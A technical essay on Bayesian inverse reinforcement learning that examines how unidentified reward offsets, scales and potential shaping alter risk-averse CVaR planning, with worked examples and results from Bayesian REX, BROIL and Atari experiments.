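Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a demonstrator who makes mistakes, and the mistakes carry information. The likelihood that Brown and Niekum used is known as the Boltzmann model. Written out in full, it gives action a in state s the probability

exp(beta × Q*(s, a)) / (sum over actions a' of exp(beta × Q*(s, a')))

where Q*(s, a) assumes optimal actions after a. Adding b to every reward adds b/(1 − gamma) to every Q*. The numerator and the denominator then grow by the same factor, which cancels. Potential shaping subtracts Phi(s) from all the Q* values in state s, and this cancels too. The likelihood of the demonstrations is therefore the same for every offset, and the posterior of the offset, given the scale and everything else about the reward, is exactly its prior. More demonstrations do not change this.

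A constant added to every reward cancels only if the likelihood keeps its denominator. Ramachandran and Amir wrote the denominator as a normalizing constant and dropped it in their proof that the sampler converges quickly, but it depends on the reward. A sampler that left it out would assign higher likelihood to higher rewards, whatever the demonstrated behaviour. With gamma = 0.95 and beta = 1, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step would multiply the likelihood by e², or about 7.4, for each demonstrated action. The posterior would then concentrate near the upper limit that the prior sets.

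Skalse and his co-workers worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, however much data there is. The table gives their results for endless tasks with a known beta, leaving aside redistribution and transitions that cannot occur.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The optimal policy | Everything except which actions are best |
| Choices of a Boltzmann demonstrator | Offset and other potential shaping |
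| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from the start | Shaping with one common potential for all starting states, which includes the offset |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories from the start | The same shaping, the scale, and possibly more |

Noisy comparisons determine more about the reward than error-free ones. Error-free comparisons show only which trajectory is better. A Boltzmann judge errs more often when two trajectories are close in value, so the error rate measures how far apart their values are.

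For a single learned reward, the remaining ambiguity is harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) combines the theorem about rankings with the result for Boltzmann demonstrators to show that, if the model of the demonstrator is right, the learned reward ranks all policies as the true one does. Skalse and colleagues likewise regard ambiguity as unproblematic when all compatible rewards lead to the same result in the intended application. But their applications use one reward function at a time, while CVaR is computed from a whole distribution of rewards, and replacing just one sample with an equivalent reward can change its value.

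### Scale and inverse temperature

Multiplying a reward by c multiplies all its Q* values by c. In the Boltzmann likelihood these values appear only multiplied by beta, so the likelihood depends on beta and c only through their product.

When two actions differ in value by g, the demonstrator picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−beta × g)). If this happens 90% of the time, beta × g must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, so g is 2.2 if beta = 1 and 0.22 if beta = 10. A researcher who sets beta by hand therefore also sets the unit of reward. If beta is unknown, the demonstrations determine only the product beta × g, and how it is split between beta and g depends on the prior.

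The ratio between two gaps can be estimated without knowing beta. A demonstrator who is right 90% of the time in one state and 99% of the time in another has a beta × g of 2.2 in the first and 4.6 in the second, so the second gap is about 2.1 times the first. This assumes that beta is the same in every state and that errors follow the logistic formula. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points to observable differences between human behaviour and data simulated from the standard models, so ratios estimated from human demonstrations call for some caution.

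In the two-reward example, the scale of a candidate reward affects its posterior probability. Suppose that beta = 1 and that the demonstrator takes the risky action once. The likelihood of this choice is 0.998 under R1, where the risky action is better by 6, and 0.047 under R2, where it is worse by 3. The probability of R1 therefore rises from 50% to 95%. Adding 20 to both returns under R2 would not change these numbers. Dividing R2 by 10, however, would shrink the gap to 0.3 and raise the likelihood under R2 to 0.43, so the probability of R1 would rise only to 70%. The same action is optimal under the smaller R2, but the demonstrator is more likely to choose the other one by mistake.

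The problem is worse when the demonstrator makes no errors, meaning that every demonstrated choice is the better one under the candidate reward. Each factor in the likelihood then rises toward 1 as the scale c increases, so a larger scale always fits at least as well as a smaller one. With a uniform prior on c between 0 and M, the posterior density never falls as c increases, so the posterior mean is at least M/2.

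If an expert makes ten correct choices between two actions, each with a gap of c, and beta is 1, integrating the likelihood gives a posterior mean for c of 6.3 when M = 10 and 51.4 when M = 100. With a hundred correct choices, the mean for M = 10 rises only to 7.4. The demonstrations rule out very small values of c, because an expert with so little at stake would have made more mistakes. Above those values, the estimated scale depends mainly on the M chosen for the prior.

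A learner that assumes the wrong beta can still infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly. The Boltzmann policy for R at beta = 10 is also the Boltzmann policy for 10R at beta = 1, so if the demonstrator's beta is 10 and the learner assumes 1, the inferred reward is ten times too large but the ranking is unchanged. This is an instance of a general lemma by Skalse and Abate, which states that a model is robust to exactly those errors that amount to replacing the reward with an equivalent one. The lemma concerns a learner that has unlimited data and keeps one reward, and it does not cover priors that set their own scale for the reward.

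### The priors in use

Ramachandran and Amir proposed several priors and recommended choosing among them based on the kind of task. Each prior also implies an assumption about the offset or scale of the rewards, though none was intended to.

The uniform prior allows each state's reward to lie between −R_max and R_max. Given the differences between the states' rewards, the offset is uniform over an interval of width 2R_max − D, where D is the largest difference. With R_max = 1, D = 0.5 and gamma = 0.95, this width is 1.5. The return of any fixed policy varies by 30 across the interval, while the returns of two policies differ by at most 10 under any one of these reward functions. Most of the spread in returns therefore comes from the offset, about which the demonstrations provide no information.

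For users who do not want to specify R_max, Ramachandran and Amir suggested the improper prior P(R) = 1, which weights all real-valued rewards equally and does not integrate to 1. With the properly normalized Boltzmann likelihood, this prior gives no posterior distribution, however many demonstrations there are, because the likelihood does not depend on the offset and its integral over all offsets is therefore infinite. In a sampler, the offset would drift without limit, and the reported CVaR would depend on how long the sampler ran.

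A Gaussian prior avoids this. If the rewards of n states are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, their average has a standard deviation of s/√n and is independent of the differences between them. The likelihood depends only on the differences, so the posterior of the average is the same as its prior. With 100 states and s = 1, the average reward keeps a standard deviation of 0.1, which contributes a standard deviation of 2 to the return at gamma = 0.95.

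The Laplacian prior, meant for tasks in which most states have negligible rewards, penalizes the sum of the absolute rewards. If the differences between rewards are fixed, the most probable offset under this prior puts the median reward at zero. This assumption about the task may well be sensible where zero means that nothing of interest happens, but it isn't learned from the expert. For planning problems with a few valuable goal states, Ramachandran and Amir proposed a Beta prior, which favours rewards near either end of the allowed range. For adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, they used an Ising prior to correlate the rewards of neighbouring states.

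They also correctly observed that multiplying the rewards by a constant after computing the posterior mean does not change the optimal policy. The same holds for CVaR if every sample is multiplied by the same constant, because this multiplies every policy's CVaR by that constant. It does not follow that each sample can have its own constant.

### Trajectories of unequal length

Preferences between trajectories behave somewhat differently from demonstrated actions. In Bayesian REX, the likelihood depends on the difference between the two trajectories' undiscounted summed rewards. Adding b to the reward at every step changes this difference by b times the difference in the trajectories' lengths. If the lengths are equal, the offset cancels, and its posterior given everything else is again its prior.

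Preferences between trajectories of unequal length do contain information about the offset. Suppose two trajectories would score the same without the offset, and one is ten steps longer. If a judge with beta = 1 prefers the longer one 90% of the time, then b = 0.22. Skalse and colleagues' catalogue lists noisy comparisons of fragments of any length as determining the reward completely for the same reason, since these include comparisons between a single step and no step. Their theorems do not cover restrictions on length, which they list as future work.

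A small constant in the reward for each step can add up over a long episode. In the Atari game Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues noticed that better policies also survived longer, from about 1,370 steps for the weakest of four to 2,965 for the strongest. They suspected that the learned reward might add a small amount at every step regardless of what the agent did. To check this, they evaluated a policy that does nothing and lasts until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps. Its true score was 0, but its mean return over the posterior was 102.5, against 57.6 for the strongest policy. The lower bound on its return at alpha = 0.95 was −1,557.1.

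Per step, the mean is about 0.001 and the lower bound about −0.016. An uncertainty of less than 0.02 in the reward for an uneventful step is enough to separate a return that looks excellent from one that looks catastrophic. Because the episodes here differ in length, the constant determines whether surviving is worth anything. If the episodes had a fixed length, the same uncertainty would not affect which policy is better, but it would still widen the distribution of returns.

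### A feature that the data never showed

Some of the uncertainty that the data leave does affect which policies are better. With a linear reward w · phi(s), multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor gives an equivalent reward, but changing the weight of a single feature generally does not. If no demonstration contains that feature, its weight is as unidentified as the overall scale. Risk-averse planning is meant to make the policy cautious about such weights.

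Suppose a robot's shortest path crosses a type of cell that no demonstration entered. Crossing it adds an unknown weight W to the return, and the prior for W is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. A detour around the cell lowers the return by 2. The data contain no information about W, so its posterior is the same as its prior.

A risk-neutral agent crosses, since 0 is better than −2. For a normal distribution at alpha = 0.95, the average of the worst 5% lies 2.063 standard deviations below the mean, so crossing has a CVaR of −2.063s, while the detour has a CVaR of −2. An agent that maximizes CVaR therefore takes the detour when s exceeds 2/2.063, or about 0.97. With the soft-robust objective, the threshold is 0.97/(1 − lambda), which is 4.85 at lambda = 0.8.

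Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies both s and the detour penalty by 10, so the agent's choice stays the same. But the prior supplies s, while the detour penalty may come from demonstrations, which determine only the product of beta and the penalty. Suppose that elsewhere the demonstrator chose the shorter of two such paths 88% of the time, which makes this product equal to 2. If the learner assumes beta = 1, the penalty is 2, and at s = 0.5 the agent crosses the unseen cell, with a CVaR of −1.03. If it assumes beta = 10, the penalty is only 0.2 and the agent avoids the cell, even though the demonstrations and the prior for that cell are the same. So the confound between beta and scale can affect the agent's choice even when the uncertainty is about a real preference, because the prior for the unseen weight has a fixed unit.

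Javed and colleagues tested a situation of this kind with Reacher, a simulated two-jointed robot arm that has to bring its tip to a target. Their data were five preferences between demonstrations in which the arm never entered a certain region of the table. In the later tests the target moved around, and the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The reward had two features, being at the target and being in the region, and each pair of weights was scaled to unit L2 norm. The weight on the target was strongly positive in all sampled rewards, while the weight on the region ranged from −1 to +1.

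| Method | Steps in the uncertain region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Preference-based RL | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The figures are averages over three random seeds and 100 episodes of 200 steps each, with alpha = 0.9 and lambda = 0.15 for PG-BROIL. PG-BROIL stayed out of the region and reached the target, while GAIL and RAIL also stayed out but hardly ever reached the target. PG-BROIL's advantage over Bayesian REX at the target is small compared with the standard deviations of 60 to 70 steps. The difference in the region is the relevant result, though the numbers vary widely there too, with a standard deviation of 35 for Bayesian REX.

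Javed and colleagues explain that the mean reward gave the region a positive weight, so the Bayesian REX policy gained reward by entering it. Since no demonstration entered the region, its weight w drops out of every summed reward, and the likelihood depends only on the target's weight, which the norm fixes at √(1 − w²), the same value for w and −w. If the prior also treats the two signs alike, the exact posterior mean of w is zero, so the positive mean presumably came from the finite sample or from an asymmetry in the sampler. With a mean of zero, the policy would have gained nothing by staying in the region, though it might still have cut through, so the reported gap may overstate what risk aversion contributes.

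The norm also ties the two weights together. In a sample with w = −0.9, the target's weight is only 0.44, and with w = −1 it would be zero, so the extremes of the reported range must be approximate. Uncertainty about the region therefore makes the target's value uncertain too, even though the sign of the target's weight is not in doubt.

Reacher is in one respect a cleaner test than TrashBot, because no sampled reward can add a constant to all states. Every sample gives a reward of exactly zero wherever the arm is neither at the target nor in the region. In TrashBot, the white and grey weights together could add such a constant.

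## How uncertainty about the offset changes the chosen policy

Adding the same number to every outcome does not change how CVaR ranks policies. In reward learning, however, the outcomes are returns under different sampled rewards, and each sampled reward can have its own constant. If R1 carries a constant b1 and R2 a constant b2, we can subtract b1 from every outcome without changing the ranking, but the difference b2 − b1 remains in the returns under R2 and can affect the ranking.

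### The two-reward example with an offset

Let b be that difference, added to both returns under R2. An agent that takes the risky action with probability p gets 4 + 6p under R1 and 3 − 3p + b under R2. At alpha = 0.5, CVaR is the smaller of the two. The return under R1 rises with p and the return under R2 falls, and they are equal at p = (b − 1)/9. The best p is therefore 0 for b ≤ 1, (b − 1)/9 for 1 < b < 10, and 1 for b ≥ 10.

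| b | Offset per step at gamma = 0.95 | Best p | Return under R1 | Return under R2 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1/3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 2/3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The last row gives the answer to the opening question, where the constant was 1 per step. The risky action's mean return is 1.5 higher than the safe action's in every row, because b raises both means by b/2. A risk-neutral agent therefore takes the risky action whatever b is, while an agent that maximizes CVaR goes from never taking it to always taking it as b changes.

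Changing b does not change anything the user cares about. Whatever b is, the safe action has a regret of 6 under R1, and the risky action has a regret of 3 under R2.

The agent looks for a policy that has the same return under both rewards, and the offset b determines which policy that is. It is the safe action at b = 1, a mixture for b between 1 and 10, and the risky action at b = 10.

Changing the degree of risk aversion hardly helps, because in this example it can only turn the offset's effect on or off, not reduce it gradually. Under the soft-robust objective, increasing p beyond (b − 1)/9 changes the score at a rate of 4.5 lambda − 3. This rate is negative for every lambda below 2/3, so all those values give the same p as pure CVaR, while all higher values give p = 1. Varying alpha also switches p between these two values, at alpha = 0.25.

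### Shifting the features

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, where the agent learns from a written reward function instead of demonstrations. The agent treats the reward function a designer wrote for a training environment as evidence about what the designer wants. It samples weight vectors w that fit this evidence, then picks the trajectory whose lowest return across the samples is highest. Maximizing CVaR gives the same choice when alpha is high enough.

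They prove that adding a fixed vector phi_0 to the features of every trajectory in the training environment leaves the posterior over w unchanged, but note in an appendix that the same shift can change the risk-averse plan. The shift adds w · phi_0 to every return under weights w, so each sampled reward gets a different offset.

In the illustration with two actions, shifting the features so that those of the second action are all zero makes its return zero under every sampled reward. The agent will then choose the second action unless the first is better under every sample. Shifting the features so that the first action's are all zero would favour the first action for the same reason. In the two-reward example, these two conventions correspond to b = 1, where the safe action has a constant return, and b = 10, where the risky one does.

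Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behaviour clearly undesirable, because the zero of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary, and conclude that rewards need a reference point. They compared three candidate reference points. Brown and colleagues developed a version of BROIL that subtracts the demonstrator's return from the policy's return under each reward.

### Offsets unrelated to the rest of the reward

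So far the offset has depended on which reward is true. Random offsets that are as likely to raise R1 as R2 average out for the mean but not for CVaR.

Suppose that each of the two rewards includes a constant that is +c or −c with equal probability, which gives four equally likely cases. At alpha = 0.5, the tail consists of the two lowest returns. If c is small, these are the two R2 cases, and the agent prefers the safe action as before. If c is large, they are the two cases with −c, one from each reward. Their average is the mean return minus c, so the agent maximizes the mean. The best p is (2c − 1)/9, limited to the range from 0 to 1. When c is at least 5, which is 0.25 per step at gamma = 0.95, the agent makes the same choice as a risk-neutral one.

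With 2,000 sampled rewards and alpha = 0.95, the agent maximizes its average return over the worst 5% of samples. If differences in offset are much larger than all other differences in return, these are the 100 samples with the lowest offsets, whatever the policy. If the offsets are also unrelated to the rest of the reward, those 100 samples are a random draw from the posterior, and their average reward approximates the posterior mean. With only 20 samples, as in the TrashBot experiment, the agent would optimize a single arbitrary draw.

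### Normally distributed returns

Normal distributions show how fast caution disappears. The derivation here is worked from the definitions and comes from none of the papers.

Suppose that a policy's return over the posterior is m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The translation and scaling properties give a CVaR of m + s × CVaR(Z). At alpha = 0.95, the lowest 5% of Z lies below −1.645, and its average is minus the normal density at that point divided by 0.05, or −0.1031/0.05. Hence

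CVaR = m − ks, with k about 2.06

Now add an independent, normally distributed offset with mean zero and standard deviation t, measured in units of return. The variances add up, so

CVaR = m − k√(s² + t²)

For example, policy A might have m = 10 and s = 5, and policy B might have m = 7 and s = 1. A is better on average, but its return is more uncertain.

| t | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
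| 0 | −0.3 | 4.9 | B |
| 5 | −4.6 | −3.5 | B |
| 10 | −13.1 | −13.7 | A |
| 20 | −32.5 | −34.3 | A |
| 50 | −93.6 | −96.2 | A |

The two policies tie when √(25 + t²) − √(1 + t²) = 3/k, which happens at t ≈ 7.5. At gamma = 0.95, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.37 in the reward per step.

For large t, √(s² + t²) is close to t + s²/(2t). The kt term in the penalty is the same for every policy, so it does not affect the choice. The penalty for the policy's own risk is only ks²/(2t), which falls towards zero as t grows, so the agent becomes risk-neutral. If one policy has the higher mean and another has the higher CVaR when t = 0, the agent chooses the one with the higher mean once t is large enough. It takes this risk even though the reported CVaR keeps getting worse, which on its own would suggest that the agent had become more pessimistic.

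The result also depends on the shape of the offset's distribution. If the offset is uniform, and so has no long tail, the agent switches from B to A only when the width reaches about 64 (a standard deviation of 18). The uniform prior discussed earlier, with rewards between −1 and 1, spread returns over a width of 30, which would only reduce B's lead over A from 5.2 to 1.4. The Gaussian prior over 100 states gave t = 2, which is also too small to cause the switch. So an ordinary prior need not reverse a given choice, but it makes the agent less cautious by an amount that nobody set deliberately.

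### When the offset and the return are correlated

Independence was an assumption. If the offset has correlation rho with a policy's return, the variance of their sum is s² + t² + 2 rho s t. For large t its square root approaches t + rho × s, and after dropping the common amount kt, the agent maximizes

m − k × rho × s

At rho = 0 this is the risk-neutral limit. At rho = 1 the agent is as cautious as it would be with no offset, and at rho = −1 it maximizes m + ks and seeks risk. If both policies have the same rho, the agent chooses A when rho is below about 0.36 and B when it is above. The correlation rho can also differ between policies, and then the offset shifts the choice towards policies whose returns tend to be high when the offset is low.

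The data cannot determine rho, because its value depends on which member of each equivalence class counts as having no offset. Suppose one researcher encodes the features as phi and assumes an offset independent of the returns, while a second uses phi + phi_0. For each sampled reward, the second researcher's return is higher by w · phi_0, so her offset must be lower by w · phi_0 to give the same total as the first researcher's. Because this difference varies with w, an offset that is independent of the returns in one encoding is generally correlated with them in the other. Assuming independence therefore fixes a zero point for every reward, which the assumption was meant to avoid.

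### Potential shaping

Potential shaping has the same effect. If each sampled reward R_i has its own potential Phi_i, the expected return under R_i changes by −E[Phi_i(s_0)], which differs between samples. All the results above apply with this shift in place of b.

For instance, a robot may be unsure which of two places the user wants it to reach. One candidate reward function rewards only arrival at the first place. The other rewards arrival at the second place and also progress toward it, through a potential equal to minus the number of steps left. If the robot starts 10 steps from the second place, the potential starts at −10, and the progress rewards add 10 to every return under the second candidate. In the two-reward example, adding progress rewards like these to R2 would be enough to switch the agent from the safe action to the risky one. These rewards make learning easier but don't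 reflect how much the user wants the robot to get there.

Unlike adding a constant, shaping can shift returns by different amounts from different starting states. Suppose the sampled reward functions give different amounts of reward for progress, so that Phi_i(s) = −c_i × d(s), where d(s) is the distance to the goal and c_i is unrelated to anything else. The spread of the offsets is then proportional to the distance. An agent that plans from a known starting state would act almost risk-neutrally far from the goal and more cautiously near it, though nothing in the user's preferences explains the difference. For a language model, the prompt acts as the starting state, so reward models have a separate offset for each prompt. Skalse and colleagues proved that even an error-free ranking of all lotteries over trajectories still permits shaping with a potential that has the same value at every starting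 state.

### A learned posterior with a large common spread

The published results of Bayesian REX allow a rough check of whether real posteriors have offsets this large. Brown and colleagues evaluated seven policies in Enduro, an Atari racing game in which the player gains a point for each car passed and loses one when a car passes the player. Four of the policies, A to D, came from successive stages of training on the true score, and one does nothing. The last two columns below are computed from their figures.

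| Policy | True score | Steps | Mean | 5% quantile | Mean minus quantile | The same, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.0 | 3,322 | 245.9 | −31.7 | 277.6 | 0.084 |
| A | 7.3 | 3,322 | 324.7 | 48.2 | 276.5 | 0.083 |
| B | 26.0 | 3,322 | 328.9 | 52.0 | 276.9 | 0.083 |
| C | 145.0 | 3,389 | 424.5 | 135.8 | 288.7 | 0.085 |
| D | 199.8 | 3,888 | 526.2 | 192.9 | 333.3 | 0.086 |
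| Trained on most probable reward | 133.6 | 3,356 | 395.2 | 113.3 | 281.9 | 0.084 |
| Trained on mean reward | 496.7 | 7,249 | 1,206.9 | 547.5 | 659.4 | 0.091 |

A car that drifts along and loses the race has nearly the same spread of returns as one that passes 26 more cars than pass it. The spread is nearly proportional to the number of steps, as it would be if the uncertainty were about a constant added to the reward at every step. This does not prove that the uncertainty is about such a constant, because two policies can have equally wide distributions without their returns rising and falling together, and we cannot tell from the quantiles whether they do. But uncertainty about driving style would produce this pattern only by coincidence.

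Four human runs of Enduro, all 3,325 steps long, show a similar pattern. One was good play, one alternated between passing and being passed, one stayed beside the last car, and one rammed other cars. The mean exceeds the quantile by 360, 360, 351 and 363 respectively. Both measures rank the runs correctly, and the gaps between runs are nearly the same under each.

If the common spread is an offset, the formula for normal distributions applies with 1.645 in place of 2.06, since the measure is VaR. A gap of 277 then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 168. If a policy added an independent risk with a standard deviation of 20, its 5% quantile would fall by 33 without the offset, but by only 2 with it. A risk-averse planner using this posterior would therefore ignore most of the uncertainty that depends on its choice of policy.

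The lower end of the distribution also depends on a modelling choice. Brown and colleagues excluded every reward function that gives the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return, because they wanted rewards on which reinforcement learning works well. They say this only shifts the range of returns, because the ranking likelihood is invariant to affine transformations. But the likelihood is invariant to offsets only if all demonstrations are equally long, and rescaling changes it when beta is fixed at 1, as it was here. Even a pure shift affects the quantile, because the amount needed to raise the lowest-ranked demonstration's return to zero differs from sample to sample.

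### Episodes of varying length

In Atari games an episode ends when the player runs out of lives or time, so adding a constant to the reward at each step no longer gives an equivalent reward. The translation property does not apply to this constant, and even when all the samples share it, it can change the agent's choice because it raises the returns of long-lived policies more than those of short-lived ones.

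Brown and colleagues also ran their do-nothing test in games besides Beam Rider. For each game, the table compares the idle policy with policy D, the best of the four policies trained on the true score. The last column, calculated from the others, is the constant that would have to be added to every sampled reward at each step to reverse the two policies' ranking by 5% quantile.

| Game | Policy | True score | Steps | Mean | 5% quantile | Constant that reverses the order |
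|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | D | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 | |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | +0.0164 |
| Seaquest | D | 887.6 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 | |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −0.0084 |
| Breakout | D | 41.2 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 | |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | +0.0009 |

Beam Rider is the case in which the method works as intended, because the idle policy has a higher mean than D but a lower quantile. Adding a constant c to the reward at each step changes the idle policy's quantile to −1,557.1 + 99,994c and D's to 31.5 + 2,965c. These are equal at c = 0.0164, and above that value the idle policy has the higher quantile too. Subtracting just 0.0005 per step would give D the higher mean, so the quantile would not be needed to reject the idle policy. The mean and the quantile therefore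 favor different policies only when c is between −0.0005 and 0.0164.

A constant of 0.0164 is nearly as large as the reward D collects per step under the mean reward, about 0.019. But rankings of ordinary play would provide little evidence against it. From A to D, each better policy in Beam Rider also lasts longer, so a positive constant widens every gap between their predicted returns. The smallest gap, between A and B, is 5.6, at which a judge with beta = 1 already prefers B 99.6% of the time, so adding the constant raises the likelihood of such a ranking only very slightly. Demonstrations of different lengths can determine the constant in principle, but here the longer demonstrations are also the better ones.

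In Seaquest, for example, the idle policy has a far higher quantile return than any other policy. Under the posterior mean, it earns 0.0247 per step, and policy D earns 0.0246. The learned reward is close to a constant amount for each step the agent stays alive. More than 95% of the samples give the idle policy a large positive return, so no cautious evaluation under this posterior could have caught the error.

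Brown and colleagues corrected this by adding one more demonstration, a ranked idle segment of 3,000 steps, and sampling again. The idle policy then had a mean of −321.7 and a quantile of −578.2, while D had 3.2 and 1.5. One demonstration was enough because its ranking conflicted strongly with the old mean reward, under which 3,000 idle steps are worth about 74 and policy B, which outscored every demonstration, was worth 53.6. If the idle segment ranked below a demonstration worth at most 53.6, that ranking would have a probability of about one in a billion under the old reward.

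In Breakout, the idle policy never releases the ball. Before any correction, its mean was three times D's. Its quantile of 1.0 was below D's but above the 0.5 of policy A, which scores about two points per game, so the quantile was only weak evidence that the idle policy was bad. After the researchers added the two rankings described earlier, the idle policy's mean fell to −5.0 and its quantile to −13.5, while D's mean rose to 26.3 and its quantile to 17.1. The constant needed to reverse their order grew from 0.0009 to 0.0051 per step.

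*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) reports an earlier version of the same experiment, in which the idle Breakout policy ran for 99,994 steps. Its mean was 6,256.2, against 21.5 for D, and its quantile was −134.9, well below the −1.7 of policy A. This is a much clearer warning than the later version gave. The two versions used different features, weight norms and run lengths, so one cannot say which of these caused the difference. If the reward function gives all idle steps similar rewards, a run 14 times as long has a mean and a quantile about 14 times as large. Whether the longer run raises or lowers the quantile then depends on the sign of the reward for an idle step in the worst 5% of samples.

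The researchers tried the opposite remedy on human play in Space Invaders, cutting all the runs to a common length. In the full runs, a player who hid behind a barrier and never fired lasted 938 steps and had a quantile of 39.0. A player who shot only the aliens in two of the columns scored 315 points, lasted 728 steps and had a quantile of 25.9. Over the first 600 steps of each run, the order reversed, with quantiles of 13.8 for hiding and 15.0 for shooting, and the three runs that scored the most points ranked in the top three. When all runs have the same length, a constant added to every reward again shifts their totals equally and cannot affect the ranking. Cutting the runs also discards the real value of staying alive, which is presumably above zero in a game with a limited number of lives.

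## How uncertainty about the scale changes the chosen policy

Differences in scale between the sampled rewards can change even a risk-neutral agent's choice, whereas differences in offset do not. The calculations below again follow from the definitions.

### The scale-weighted mean

Multiplying R2 by a positive factor c leaves the safe action better under R2, because the risky action still returns 0 and the safe action now returns 3c. The mean return is 5 for the risky action and (4 + 3c)/2 for the safe one, so the risky action has the higher mean only when c is below 2. Its mean is 1.5 higher at c = 1 and 3 lower at c = 4.

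For a risk-neutral agent, a larger scale has the same effect as a higher probability. Doubling R2 leads to the same choice as raising its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. More generally, if each sampled reward is c_i times a reward of some standard size, the mean reward is proportional to the average of the standard rewards weighted by c_i. One sample with a scale of 100 therefore counts as much as a hundred samples with a scale of 1.

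Boutilier (2003) raised this problem for agents that assist a user whose utility function they don't know. Such an agent may compute a decision's expected utility under each possible utility function and then average the results. He calls this average "expected expected utility". He pointed out that the agent's choice then depends on how each utility function is represented, and he used the axioms of decision theory to examine when the averaging is sensible.

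If the scale is independent of everything else about the reward, uncertainty about it doesn't change which policy maximises the mean reward, because the average reward is only multiplied by the average scale. But the scale may well depend on the candidate reward. As explained in the discussion of priors, demonstrations that contain no mistakes under a candidate push its scale towards the upper limit of the prior, while a candidate under which the demonstrator made a few mistakes gets a moderate scale. The mean reward then favours the first candidate both because it is more probable and because its rewards are larger.

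### Scaling acts about a zero point

To see what scale does to a risk-averse agent, it helps to measure returns relative to the safe action first. The safe action is then worth 0 under both rewards, and the risky action is worth 6 under R1 and −3c under R2. At alpha = 0.5, the risky action has a mean of 3 − 1.5c and a CVaR of −3c, so its soft-robust score is positive when

lambda × (3 − 1.5c) > (1 − lambda) × 3c, that is, lambda > 2c/(2 + c)

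The agent switches to the risky action at lambda = 2/3 when c = 1, as before, and at lambda = 2/7 when c = 1/3. As expected, the agent is more cautious when it can lose more under R2.

On the original returns, pure CVaR can do the opposite. With lambda = 0 and alpha = 0.5, the agent maximizes the smaller of 4 + 6p and c(3 − 3p). For c up to 4/3, the return under R2 is the smaller one at every p, and the agent takes the safe action. For larger c, the best p is where the two returns are equal:

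p = (3c − 4)/(6 + 3c)

At c = 4, p = 4/9, so quadrupling the reward under which the risky action is bad moves the agent from never taking that action to taking it almost half the time. As c grows further, p approaches 1.

Subtracting 10 from all four returns before scaling R2 does not change the choice at c = 1. The returns under R2 become −10 for the risky action and −7 for the safe one, and multiplying them by 4 gives −40 and −28. R2 then has the lower return at every p, so the agent stays with the safe action. It does so for any c above 1, and takes more risk only when c is below 1.

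| c | Risk-neutral choice | Lambda at which the agent switches, relative to the safe action | Best p at lambda = 0, original returns | Best p at lambda = 0, after subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Risky | 2/7 | 0 | 11/21 |
| 1 | Risky | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Tie | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 4 | Safe | Never | 4/9 | 0 |
| 10 | Safe | Never | 13/18 | 0 |

The reason is that multiplication stretches returns away from zero, so it also moves any return that is not at zero. The scaled return under R2 can be written as

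c(3 − 3p) = (3 − 3cp) + 3(c − 1)

The expression in the first pair of brackets makes the agent more cautious by enlarging the loss from the risky action while keeping the safe action at 3. The last term is an offset like those discussed earlier, and it makes the agent bolder by taking R2 out of the tail. At c = 4 the offset is 9, which on its own would give p = 8/9, but the larger loss reduces this to 4/9. If we subtract 10, the safe action returns −7 under R2 and the offset becomes −7(c − 1). The offset now has the opposite sign, so both effects favour the safe action.

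A researcher could easily pick one of these zero points without noticing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed that the zero of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary. But in the example, the choice of zero determines whether doubling the stakes of a hypothesis makes the agent more or less careful about it.

### Scales that vary at random

Independent random scales can make an agent more or less cautious, depending on the zero point, whereas independent random offsets make it less cautious.

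Suppose there are 2,000 samples, half of them R1 and half R2, and one in ten of each kind is multiplied by ten. The average scale is now 1.9, so the risky action's lead in mean return grows from 1.5 to 2.85. At alpha = 0.95, the tail holds 100 samples, and the change in the risky action's CVaR deficit depends on where zero lies on the reward scale.

| Zero point | Switching lambda, equal scales | Switching lambda, one sample in ten enlarged |
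|---|---|---|
| Original returns | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| After subtracting 10 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Relative to the safe action | 0.67 | 0.91 |

With the original returns, none of which is negative, the enlarged samples add nothing to the tail. The risky action's deficit in CVaR stays at 3 while its lead in the mean grows, so a lambda of 0.51 is enough for it to be chosen. In the other two cases, the risky action's worst 100 samples are exactly the enlarged copies of R2, and its deficit in CVaR is 30.

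The tail tends to consist of the rewards with the smallest scale when all returns are positive, and of those with the largest scale when all returns are negative, as with costs. The choice of policy matters least under the rewards with the smallest scale.

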